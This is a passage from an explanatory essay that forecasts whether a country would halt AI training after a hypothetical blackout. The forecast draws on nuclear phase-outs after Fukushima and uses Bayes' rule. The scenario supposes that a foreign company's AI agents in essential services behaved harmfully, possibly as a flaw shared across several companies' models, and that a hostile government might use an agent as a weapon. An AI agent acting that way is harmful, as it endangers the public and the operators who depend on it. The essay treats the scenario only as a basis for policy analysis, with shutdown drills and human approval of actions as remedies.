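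This time B suspends the agents and orders its own developer to stop large training runs for three months. Officials call this temporary, and they may mean it. But the government also asks a commission whether the country should be building such models at all. Before the three months are over, parliament restores the old law with the support of the main parties. The agents return under new restrictions, but the developer does not resume large training runs.

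| | B resembles France | B resembles Germany |
|---|---|---|
| What B suspends | The foreign company's agents in essential services | The same agents, and large training runs at home |
| For how long | Two to three months | Three months for the agents; no set end for training |
| Terms for the agents' return | Fix the flaw, limit the agents' access, pass a shutdown drill | The same, with a person approving important actions |
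| Terms for training | Continues, with new duties to test and report | Resumes only if parliament changes the law |
| Rough chance of a halt | 5% | 50% |

The percentages are guesses. The first is lower than the 14% or so of countries with reactors that turned to a phase-out after Fukushima, because this version of B lacks almost everything that made a phase-out likely in Germany. The second is no higher than 50% because AI companies may have more political influence than German utilities had in 2011, and because a new government can easily drop such a policy, as Japan's did with its planned phase-out.

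Even the second version of B would not stop AI everywhere. B's citizens could keep using new models from abroad unless it blocked those too, just as Germans can still import French nuclear electricity. The halt might also be easier to reverse than Germany's. A reactor is very hard to restart once its owner has begun to dismantle it, but a developer that had kept its chips and staff could resume training within weeks.

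### What would change the forecast?

The forecast for a country can be updated with Bayes' rule. For an average country, the starting point, for lack of a better one, is the nuclear share of 14%, or odds of about 0.16 to 1. Learning a fact that is three times as likely in countries that will halt as in those that won't raises the odds to about 0.49 to 1, a chance of about 33%. Two such facts would raise the chance to almost 60% if they were independent, but they seldom would be.

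The best predictor of a halt would probably be an existing law or a major party's promise to stop training, which observers could know about before any disaster. The next best would be the result of the investigation. If testers found the same behaviour in models from several companies, including B's own, officials could no longer treat the disaster as a foreign company's mistake. If testers traced it to one badly configured product, a halt would become less likely.

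Harm inside B would also raise the chance of a halt, particularly if the blackout crossed the border. If a hostile government were involved, the chance would probably fall. If that government had used the agent as a weapon, people in B would blame the attacker, and many would want better AI for their own defence.

The best evidence of whether the United States or China would halt would be the other's behaviour. Either country would be much more likely to halt if its rival offered to stop in a way that inspectors could verify, and less likely if its rival publicly promised to keep going. Neighbours' behaviour would be a better guide for smaller countries, as the cluster of nuclear phase-outs in Western Europe suggests.

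Germany decided on its nuclear phase-out without much of a jump in public concern, so a sudden jump should change the forecast less than one might expect. A halt would be more likely if most people in B already opposed more powerful AI before the blackout, and a party was ready to act on that opposition, than if their fear began with the blackout.
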